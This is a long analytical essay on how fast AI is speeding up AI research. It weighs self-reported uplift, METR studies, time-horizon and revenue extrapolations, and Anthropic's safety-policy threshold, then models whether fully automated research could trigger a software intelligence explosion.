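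Others have made the same conversion with different results. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, guesses that making each researcher about 5 times as fast would double overall progress. It says the AI Futures Project's model implies a figure of around 8. Anthropic had said that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it was then observing, or about 40. Redwood was very sceptical of that estimate. In Cotra's formula, it would mean that labour has a weight of only 0.25 to 0.3.

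### Why people misjudge their own speed

Cotra notes that her tenfold estimate is close to that of Anthropic's staff. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average in October 2026. METR's own experiments show why it treated these polls as very loose evidence.

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced software developers did some of their real tasks with AI tools and some without. METR's *June-August 2025 progress report* (2025) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers thought it was making them faster. The tools are long out of date, but the trial still shows that people can misjudge whether AI is helping them, as well as how much.

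METR's follow-up experiment found that developers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI. This probably understates the true effect, because METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a selection bias. By then, many developers disliked working without AI. Some stayed out of the experiment, and others held back the tasks they least wanted to do by hand, so the study missed many of the cases where AI helped most. It also tested ordinary software work with older models than Anthropic's researchers had in October, so a large uplift at Anthropic could still be real.

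Anthropic's surveys have had more basic problems. Its February 2026 risk report relied heavily on a survey of 16 staff to argue that the company's models were far from automating research, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). In an earlier review, METR (2026) criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that judgement on other evidence.

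The reported uplift also depends on whether a company uses the median or the mean of the answers. According to *wunan's Shortform*, one Anthropic system card (the document published with a new model) gave a median self-reported uplift of 2 for heavy users, but a mean of over 3. If nine people report an uplift of 2 and one reports 20, the median is 2 and the mean is 3.8.

People also tend to answer for the tasks on which they use AI. Suppose AI makes half of a researcher's week 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged. The uplift for the whole week is

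1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12),

or about 1.85, though the researcher could honestly answer 12. And people take on work that they would not have bothered with before. A researcher who used to draw one chart for each experiment may now have an agent draw twenty. The charts come twenty times as fast, but the extra nineteen may be worth very little.

Counting code doesn't rely on people's impressions, but it has the same problem. By June 2026 Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's code and human review had become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, tried to infer from the growth in code output how much AI had sped up the researchers. If coding used to take half of their time, and each piece of code still needs the same amount of other work, even instant coding could only double their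 output. A bigger increase means either that AI has also sped up the other work or that people are producing less valuable code. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with his model and its conclusion.

### Shares of the work

In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing a measure of how much of its research and development AI performs. The measure appeared in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, alongside measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. It classifies work by how far AI or people lead it. Claude led 26% of the work, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026).

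We can use this figure to check the tenfold uplift. Suppose the 26% is a share of the time the work would take people without AI, and that AI has cut the human time for that share to zero. If AI didn't help with the other 74%, the uplift would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35. For a tenfold uplift, AI would also have to make people about 7.4 times as fast at the work they still lead, including deciding what to try and making sense of the results. That speedup is possible, but the need for it is a reason to think the true uplift may be nearer the lower end of Cotra's range.

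The share of research tasks that AI systems do is also a poor guide to how much they contribute to progress. A laboratory could hand over most of its routine experiments to AI systems and still depend on a few people to plan its largest training run. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators from several organisations check these measurements.

The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describe activity. OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, up from less than one in June, according to Pogorelec's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). By mid-August, the median researcher who used coding agents was consuming over $600 of AI computation a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the top tenth were consuming more than $7,000. A growing number of researchers ran four or more agents at once.

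An agent-workday may produce less than a human one, since an agent can spend the day on a task that a person would have dropped after an hour. The number of experiments per active experimenter is a better sign of progress, and it reached a record in August. But OpenAI acknowledges that researchers also had more compute by then, so AI may not account for the whole increase. OpenAI also expects overall progress to rise less than these measures, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

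### OpenAI's intern and its pretraining record

In autumn 2025 OpenAI set targets of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026 it announced that it had met the first. By "intern" OpenAI means a system that works under people's direction and can finish clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would keep a skilled researcher busy for several days.

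The claim is believable by that definition, given what agents were doing elsewhere by then. But OpenAI chose the definition and made the measurements, and the definition leaves out much of what people expect from a human intern, such as noticing that the assigned question is the wrong one. People at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. The second target is much harder but still falls short of full automation, because OpenAI describes a researcher that works under human supervision.

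OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, published in November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, is a different kind of evidence because it measures the models themselves. Loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 5 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely continuations.

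The sevenfold acceleration that METR calculated from this record cannot be compared directly with the doubling at Anthropic, because the two numbers are on different scales and nobody has established how much a given fall in loss adds to a model's score on an index like AECI. The loss record also covers only pretraining, and it cannot separate AI's help from other causes, such as OpenAI returning to larger pretraining runs after a pause. Still, the record makes Anthropic's acceleration harder to dismiss as a quirk of saturated benchmarks, because a second company has sped up on a measure that does not depend on them.

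### What counts as crossing a threshold?

Several companies have safety policies that call for extra precautions once AI speeds up or automates AI research beyond a set point. Google DeepMind has such thresholds and reports that Gemini 4 has not reached them.

Under the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026, the threshold is met only if the company observes or expects overall capabilities to advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI automating research, rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

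In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

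In early November Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The policy allows this because expecting a doubling is enough to meet the threshold.

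Cotra thinks the observed evidence was already sufficient. METR's estimate does not quite establish that, because it uses a different baseline from the policy's. METR compared the past year with March 2024 to October 2025, which Brinsa describes as a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI's help mattered. If that rate was 25% higher than METR's baseline, a pace of twice METR's baseline would be only 1.6 times the policy's.

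## How do forecasting models turn present trends into a date?

To get a date from a trend, a forecaster must estimate where some measure stands today, how fast it is growing, and what value it will have when the milestone arrives. Call that last value the finish line. If the measure doubles every *d* months and has to rise from *M*₀ to *M*₁, the wait is

*d* × log₂(*M*₁/*M*₀) months.

The AI Futures Project has extrapolated the time horizon of AI agents, the uplift that AI gives to programmers, and the revenue of the leading AI company. Whichever measure a forecast uses, the level that would correspond to an Automated Coder is a guess, because nobody has seen one.

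### Time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes with a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays software engineers and other specialists to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then gets six tries at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results:

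chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *k* is how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *k* is 0.86, an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours has an 80% horizon of about two hours.

The ten hours in a ten-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, and agents usually finish several times faster. The test tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, so an agent with this horizon can't necessarily do ten hours of an employee's job. The people METR times are like new freelancers, who need longer than someone who already knows the code.

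METR (2026) finds that horizons on the task set it adopted in January 2026 have doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 131 days since 2023. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five for its predecessor less than three months earlier. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test had few tasks hard enough for the model. At the pace since 2023, that interval covers almost 16 months of progress. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable.

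METR responded in November with an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The new tests include much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

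The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. One untested possibility is that METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, in which case the times for those tasks are too short and the doubling time could also be wrong. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. The best models are now well past the 30-minute mark.

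Horizons also depend heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that they are about 20 times as long on programming tasks that are cheap and easy to check as on METR's tasks, but only a half to a third as long on tasks picked at random from work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a much wider gap between test results and real work. At 80% success, horizons inferred from models' capability scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the difference may come from comparing inferred horizons with measured ones. But if the 33-fold gap is right, and an Automated Coder has to handle real work, reaching that point would take five more doublings than the test results suggest, or 20 months at four months per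 doubling.

A forecaster may also revise the threshold that the trend must reach. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo had cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He had also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Along with new test results, these changes moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

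Suppose the 80% horizon is now two hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so the horizon must double ten times, which takes 40 months at four months each. A three-year finish line would add about six months. The answer changes much more if the doublings themselves speed up or slow down:

| Each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| Takes 10% less time | 26 months |
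| Takes the same time | 40 months |
| Takes 10% more time | 64 months |

A good argument for the first row is that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, which steady doubling would never reach. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. However, METR found that steady doubling fitted the data for models released up to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January figures, by contrast predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the recent pace to a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, which can grow much faster than the overall training budget only while it is a small part of that budget.

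### Coding uplift

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project gave most weight to coding uplift rather than time horizon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) doubted that any finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. Coding uplift is a multiplier for how much AI helps software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI is no help, so they extrapolate the excess over 1. Their simplest model has three inputs: today's uplift, the time this excess takes to double, and the uplift at which an Automated Coder arrives.

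Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and a threshold of 20 for the Automated Coder. The uplift's excess over 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. That is about 21 months from mid-August 2026, so the Automated Coder arrives in spring 2028. The table counts from the same date and shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

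| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Doublings | Wait | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 4.25 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 4.25 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 7 months | 20 | 4.25 | 30 months | February 2029 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 2.7 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 8.9 | 44 months | April 2030 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 5.0 | 25 months | September 2028 |

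The choice of finish line affects the forecast date least here. Raising it from 20 to 32, the median in the group's full model, delays the date by less than four months. Uncertainty about today's uplift shifts the date much more, and people are bad at judging that uplift. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the bottom of the range in METR's follow-up experiment with software developers, as roughly the lowest possible value. A survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 gave an average uplift of 4.

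The doubling time comes mostly from the same surveys. Reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

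Exaggeration in the surveys affects this estimate only modestly if it stays constant. If staff always report twice the true excess, the doubling time is unaffected and the forecast is one doubling, or five months, too early. The error is larger if staff have come to exaggerate more as AI has become more exciting to use, because the increase in exaggeration is then mistaken for growth in uplift.

### Revenue

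The third measure is the leading AI developer's annualised revenue, meaning its current sales scaled up to a full year. An advantage of this measure is that companies count money carefully. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead relate revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than to the calendar, so that a slowdown in data centre construction, for example, would also slow the revenue forecast. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which they estimated was rising by 15 points a year. They expect growth to slow soon, and use five- to sevenfold a year as their median for the current rate.

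Revenue is the least direct of the three measures. It can rise because a company devotes more of its chips to customers or raises its prices, even if the model hasn't improved at coding. Nobody knows how much the owner of an Automated Coder would earn, since a company might keep its best model for its own research. If revenue grows sixfold a year, a sixfold error in estimating the necessary revenue shifts the forecast date by a year.

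An earlier calculation used a different endpoint: annual revenue of $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) started from revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually, and reached that endpoint around the end of 2031. The calculation was meant to estimate when AGI would arrive, but the group conceded that it was unclear what level of revenue would count as AGI.

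In August, Kokotajlo got nearly the same date for the Automated Coder from all three measures. He had guessed the inputs without working out the results in advance, and became somewhat more confident when the dates agreed. The agreement is some evidence, but weaker than three independent measurements would be, because he guessed all the inputs himself and all three measures reflect the same recent boom in coding agents.

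### The full AI Futures Model

The simple uplift calculation leaves out most of what could change the trend. Chip production might slow, and AI itself will speed up the research. The full AI Futures Model simulates these effects, with many runs that each draw different values for the uncertain inputs. Each run repeats a loop:

1. Human engineers and AI agents together produce coding labour, which makes experiments faster to set up.
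2. Coding labour and the compute available for experiments determine how many experiments the company can run.
3. Research taste determines how much the company learns from each experiment.
4. The results make software more efficient. Multiplied by training compute, this gives effective compute.
5. More effective compute means a more capable AI, which can do more of the coding and has better research taste.

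Early in a run, most of the extra speed comes from coding. Each forecaster decides how to weigh time horizon, uplift and revenue when estimating how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. After that milestone, faster coding helps less and less because experiments have to wait for chips, so research taste becomes more important. The forecasters' median estimates imply that better taste lets a company's best researcher get about four times as much from each experiment as its median researcher. The Superhuman AI Researcher arrives when AI matches the best human researcher's taste.

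In August the group added a delay to the forecast. A better algorithm helps only once the company has trained a model with it, so progress can't jump as soon as someone has the idea. Adding this delay made the fastest runs slower.

There is little evidence on research taste. Halstead cited early results from P-Zero Research suggesting that Claude Opus 5 was as good as expert humans on tasks where the right choice can be checked. METR's staff, however, found all the AI-designed evaluations useless. Both results can be right if taste, like mathematics, improves faster where there is an answer to check.

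Changes to a model's design can move its forecast dates more than new data does. The December 2025 version put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, mainly because the forecasters changed how they modelled AI's help with research. The forecasters also adjust their model's output using their own judgment. In August, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 with Halstead's inputs. Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

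### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Thomas Kwa built a smaller model in about 15 hours to see which conclusions survived simplification. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026, sets it out. Software efficiency *S* grows at the rate

(*L*/(1 − *f*))^*α* × *C*^*ζ* × *S*^(1−*β*),

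where *L* is human labour, *C* is compute and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so when AI does half of them, each of the others gets twice as much human labour. The exponents *α* and *ζ* set how much extra labour and compute help, and a higher *β* means that improvements get harder to find more quickly.

The share *f* follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. A parameter *v* sets how readily better AI turns into more automation. To go from doing 50% of the tasks to doing 99%, AI must improve its odds from 1:1 to 99:1, which requires effective compute to grow by a factor of

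99^(1/*v*).

Kwa's range for 1/*v* is 1.5 to 4.2. The low end requires effective compute to grow about a thousandfold, and the high end about 240 millionfold. At Kwa's starting rates, software efficiency grows fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. At that rate, the required growth would take under three years at the low end and seven and a half years at the high end, before counting any speed-up from the automation itself.

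Kwa's median date for 99% automation is in 2032. The model makes several cautious assumptions: AI never does quite all the work, research taste is not a separate skill, and AI labour can't make up for a shortage of human labour on the remaining tasks. Even so, research output reaches 300 to 3,000 times the present level by 2035 in most runs. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. That is a strong claim to base on eight educated guesses, and Kwa puts little weight on the exact dates.

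Kwa's best-known finding is that changing one parameter of the larger model could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The parameter sets whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less or more time than the one before, as in the 26, 40 and 64 months worked out above. At the time, the AI Futures Model depended on time horizon alone. The uplift and revenue measures added in August make it less sensitive, because the excess uplift needs only four or five more doublings, so a change of pace has fewer doublings over which to build up.

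### The revision of November 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic led the AI Futures Project to revise its forecasts less than three months after the August update. METR put the company's pace at 1.9 times its earlier level and attributed 80% of the increase to AI. AI alone has therefore raised the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7 times what it was, and Lifland and colleagues used 1.7 as their new input. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese report on the revision, this is about five months ahead of the group's reconstruction of the *AI 2027* scenario, which reaches that level in April 2027.

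In August, even Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group, implied less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. The forecasters therefore tried several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

| What they extrapolated | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |
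| Research taste, improving at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the uplift gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Labour uplift reported by staff | Mid-2028 |

The two dates for research taste depend on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. Uplift per index point gives December if the staff's own reports are accurate, and July if there was no meaningful automation a year ago, since AI's help must then have grown faster. A simple model by Tom Davidson also implies 2027, if automated research can keep speeding itself up. All of these methods except Davidson's and the full model leave out any further acceleration from automation, which makes them cautious. But most of them rely on information about one company, so they could all be wrong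 together.

The forecasters got the February date by keeping the existing model and filtering its runs. They discarded every run in which AI's contribution in November 2026 didn't match 1.7, then took the median date among the rest. When something happens that had less than a 4% chance under a model, either an unlikely event has occurred or the model is wrong. Filtering is the right response only in the first case. The forecasters suspect that the model was wrong but reached no firm conclusion about where.

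There are other reasons to distrust the February date. In the median surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the useless evaluations. However, METR tested public models, and designing evaluations is only one kind of research. The date also moved later when the forecasters required runs to match an acceleration of 1.2 in May as well as the November figure. Real acceleration seems to have grown more slowly than it typically does in runs chosen to match November alone.

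Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later came to doubt the 1.7 figure itself. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives compute for experiments as the main rival explanation. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the chips researchers use to try out ideas. A company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more of these chips. By one model, doubling the growth of experiment compute would by itself raise overall progress by a factor of 1.24.

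Tadepalli also tested whether large uplifts are plausible by working out what else they would imply. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its frontier models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of only about 1.3 and an overall acceleration of 1.10 to 1.12. The true figures should be higher, because the comparison leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, but they would have to be much higher to reach 1.7.

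After weighing all the methods, Lifland and colleagues all thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They did not adopt February as their forecast. In August, Kokotajlo's simple calculation had put the Automated Coder, an easier milestone, in spring 2028. Mowshowitz thinks the group was right to shorten its forecasts but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

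### Where would a missing idea enter?

None of these models has a separate term for a conceptual breakthrough. The forecasters assume that the trends already include the effects of new ideas, and to some extent they do. Epoch AI found that METR's time horizon, among other measures, had begun to improve faster, apparently because of reasoning models. Anyone who extrapolates from the recent data is therefore assuming that reasoning models will keep producing gains or that similar ideas will follow. Developers have already scaled up pretraining, learning from human feedback, reinforcement learning for agents, and the computation a model uses while answering. Kwa thinks that one or two more things to scale could keep progress going, and that a stall would require, among other things, that developers find none and make no breakthroughs in model design.

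This assumption is reasonable over a long period, in which several ideas will probably arrive and their timing averages out, but it is weaker over a short one. If breakthroughs come once every four years on average, there is a 75% chance of none between mid-November 2026 and the end of 2027. A forecast for 2027 therefore has to rest mainly on the view that known methods are enough, or that AI help has made breakthroughs much more frequent. A smooth trend also doesn't prove that new ideas arrive steadily, since a single idea, the transformer, produced a long run of gains.

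The assumption also fails if the measure doesn't require the missing ability. METR's original tasks are self-contained, so an agent that can't learn on the job could keep doubling its horizon on them and still perform poorly as an employee. Uplift is a better measure here because it depends on real work, so any weakness that holds engineers back already lowers it. But a weakness may matter more later. Halstead gives the example of AI whose judgement and honesty improve more slowly than its technical skill. This lag would reduce uplift only a little at first, but once the technical work was easy, it would become the main constraint and uplift would grow more slowly.

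A model can represent a missing ability as a ceiling on automation. In the AI Futures Model, the curve for coding automation levels off above 100%, by default at 105%, so AI eventually does every coding task. A missing ability could lower the ceiling to 90%. If people must do the other 10%, uplift can't exceed 1/0.10, or 10, even if AI does the rest instantly, so it never reaches Kokotajlo's threshold of 20. While AI is doing half the work, it is hard to tell from data on past automation whether the ceiling is 90% or 105%.

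A missing idea might instead only cause a delay. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an Automated Coder needs one more idea, that ideas arrive once every four years on average, and that ordinary progress continues in the meantime. The milestone then needs both the idea, if one is missing, and the ordinary progress. If the two are independent, their probabilities multiply. Halstead's unadjusted 70% by January 2030 becomes

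0.70 × (0.50 + 0.50 × 0.57),

or 55%, and 90% by January 2035 becomes 84%. These are close to the 60% and 80% that Halstead chose by judgement. The adjustment is probably too large for an Automated Coder, which needs the missing abilities least.

The possibility of a missing idea is more relevant to a Superhuman AI Researcher. If "likely in 2027" means a 60% chance before allowing for a missing idea, the same assumptions reduce that chance to 37%, or to 43% if AI help has doubled the rate at which ideas arrive.

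## Would automated research keep speeding itself up?

Once AI systems do most of the research, better software increases the research labour available from the same chips, because each chip can run more artificial researchers or more capable ones. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further one takes more work. If the labour grows faster than the work each improvement takes, progress keeps accelerating even without new chips, which researchers call a software intelligence explosion. If the work grows faster, automation gives progress a boost that gradually fades.

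### Two forces, one number

The usual summary of this race is a number called *r*. It is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort, meaning all the work done so far, doubles once. If *r* is 2, doubling the total work makes software four times as efficient. Write *S* for software efficiency and *R* for cumulative effort. Then

*S* ∝ *R*^*r*.

To double *S*, researchers must multiply *R* by 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, however, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the workforce, which halves the time any given amount of work takes. Each doubling therefore takes

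2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last. At *r* = 1.2 that is 0.89, so each doubling takes 11% less time. At *r* = 0.7 it is 1.35, so each takes 35% more. At exactly 1 the forces balance and software improves at a steady exponential rate.

Anson Ho's best guess is that software efficiency now grows tenfold a year, which means it doubles about every 3.6 months. The table is based on the assumption that full automation has cut the first doubling to one month.

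| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for 5 doublings | Time for 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% shorter | 2.8 months | 3.3 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 4 months | 6.3 months |
| 1 | The same | 5 months | 10 months |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 10 months | 53 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. Even at *r* = 0.7, the first five doublings take well under the 18 months they would take at today's pace. At *r* = 1.2, the formula gives infinite efficiency after about nine months, so the real process must hit some limit before then.

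### Estimates of *r*

When software and research effort both grow steadily, *r* is the ratio of their growth rates:

*r* = ln(yearly growth in software efficiency) / ln(yearly growth in research effort).

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts both at about threefold a year, which makes *r* equal to 1, on the boundary. Ho's estimate of tenfold a year for software would make *r* 2.1, and the ends of Ho's 80% interval, twofold and fiftyfold, would make it 0.6 and 3.6. These estimates are therefore consistent with anything from a speedup that fades to one that accelerates sharply.

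Other estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated about 1.4 for computer vision and about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) conclude that AI software has probably improved faster than the number of human researchers has grown, which would put *r* above 1. In a later model with Tom Houlden, Davidson, who works at Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, used a median of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

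Counting researchers is a poor way to measure research effort. If a company doubles its staff and triples its chips, part of the software gain comes from the extra experiments, so counting only staff overstates *r*. Coding agents have also made effort harder to measure. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. They could not include this in their estimate because nobody outside the companies knows how much research spending goes to agents.

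The software gains may be overstated too. If the transformer's advantage grows with scale, as Gundlach's group found, some of the apparent gain came from bigger training runs and would not continue on a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which progress stops once there isn't enough compute to exploit better algorithms. But they add that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because their budgets kept growing, and automated researchers with a fixed budget might look for a different kind.

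Models of this type may also err in the other direction, by understating what could happen. Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that they describe a growing supply of equally able workers. But AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### When experiments have to wait for chips

The derivation of *r* assumes that research needs only labour, but whether research keeps speeding itself up also depends heavily on how easily labour can replace the compute used in experiments. Suppose a team wants to know whether a new mix of training data is better. Labour replaces compute easily if the team can learn the answer from ten small runs and some hard thinking, but not if the benefit appears only in a huge run, because a thousand extra researchers would have to wait for the same machines.

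Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is high when one input easily replaces the other. The next table shows how much research output rises when labour grows and compute stays fixed, if the two start out equally important.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (easy) | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |
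| 1 (the Cobb–Douglas case) | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.8 (fairly poor) | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 0.5 (poor) | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |

The results in the first two columns differ much less than those in the last. So a laboratory with a modest labour surplus could easily believe that compute is not a major obstacle, and discover only later that it limits progress.

Even the Cobb–Douglas case, which has no ceiling, makes an explosion harder. If labour has a weight of *α*, doubling the labour multiplies research effort by only 2^*α*, and each doubling of software takes 2^(1/*r* − *α*) times as long as the last. With *r* at 1.2, each doubling takes 26% longer than the last if *α* is one half, compared with 11% less time if *α* is 1. With *α* at one half, *r* has to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate.

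Better software might avoid this problem by reducing the computation that experiments need. If a new method halves the computation needed to train a model of a given quality, the same chips can train twice as many such models. The number of experiments then grows in step with labour, and the threshold returns to its original value of 1. But this works only if experiments on models of that quality stay informative. If researchers always have to test ideas near the scale of their largest training run, the experiments will never need less computation.

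In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to determine how well labour and compute substitute for each other in AI research. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to examine how each company's mix of staff and chips responded to changes in relative prices. Labour and compute appeared to be good substitutes when they counted compute directly, but poor substitutes when they allowed for experiments growing along with the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the results inconclusive. They suggest that companies give teams random amounts of labour and compute and see what they achieve. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

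In a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues report, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which human contributors put in roughly $2,500 worth of work for each 1% gain. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Adding labour by running more copies of the same agent would not have helped much, because the agents had already found the improvements they were capable of finding. A more capable successor might find others, so the experiment provides little evidence about the gains from better AI.

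AI may also help with only some parts of the work. If the programs that run on chips reach 50% of the theoretical maximum speed, perfect programs can only double it. Progress could then accelerate for a while and stall because of the parts AI had not improved, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. They also distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimising code to raise a score, from broad ones, and think it plausible that the narrow ones will accelerate first. In that case software could improve explosively without producing AI that is better at law or management.

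### Several loops together

A feedback loop too weak to cause explosive growth alone can still contribute to it when combined with other loops. Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek work out the general condition for such growth in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). They model AI development as a network where progress in one field speeds up research in others and AI's economic returns pay for more computing power.

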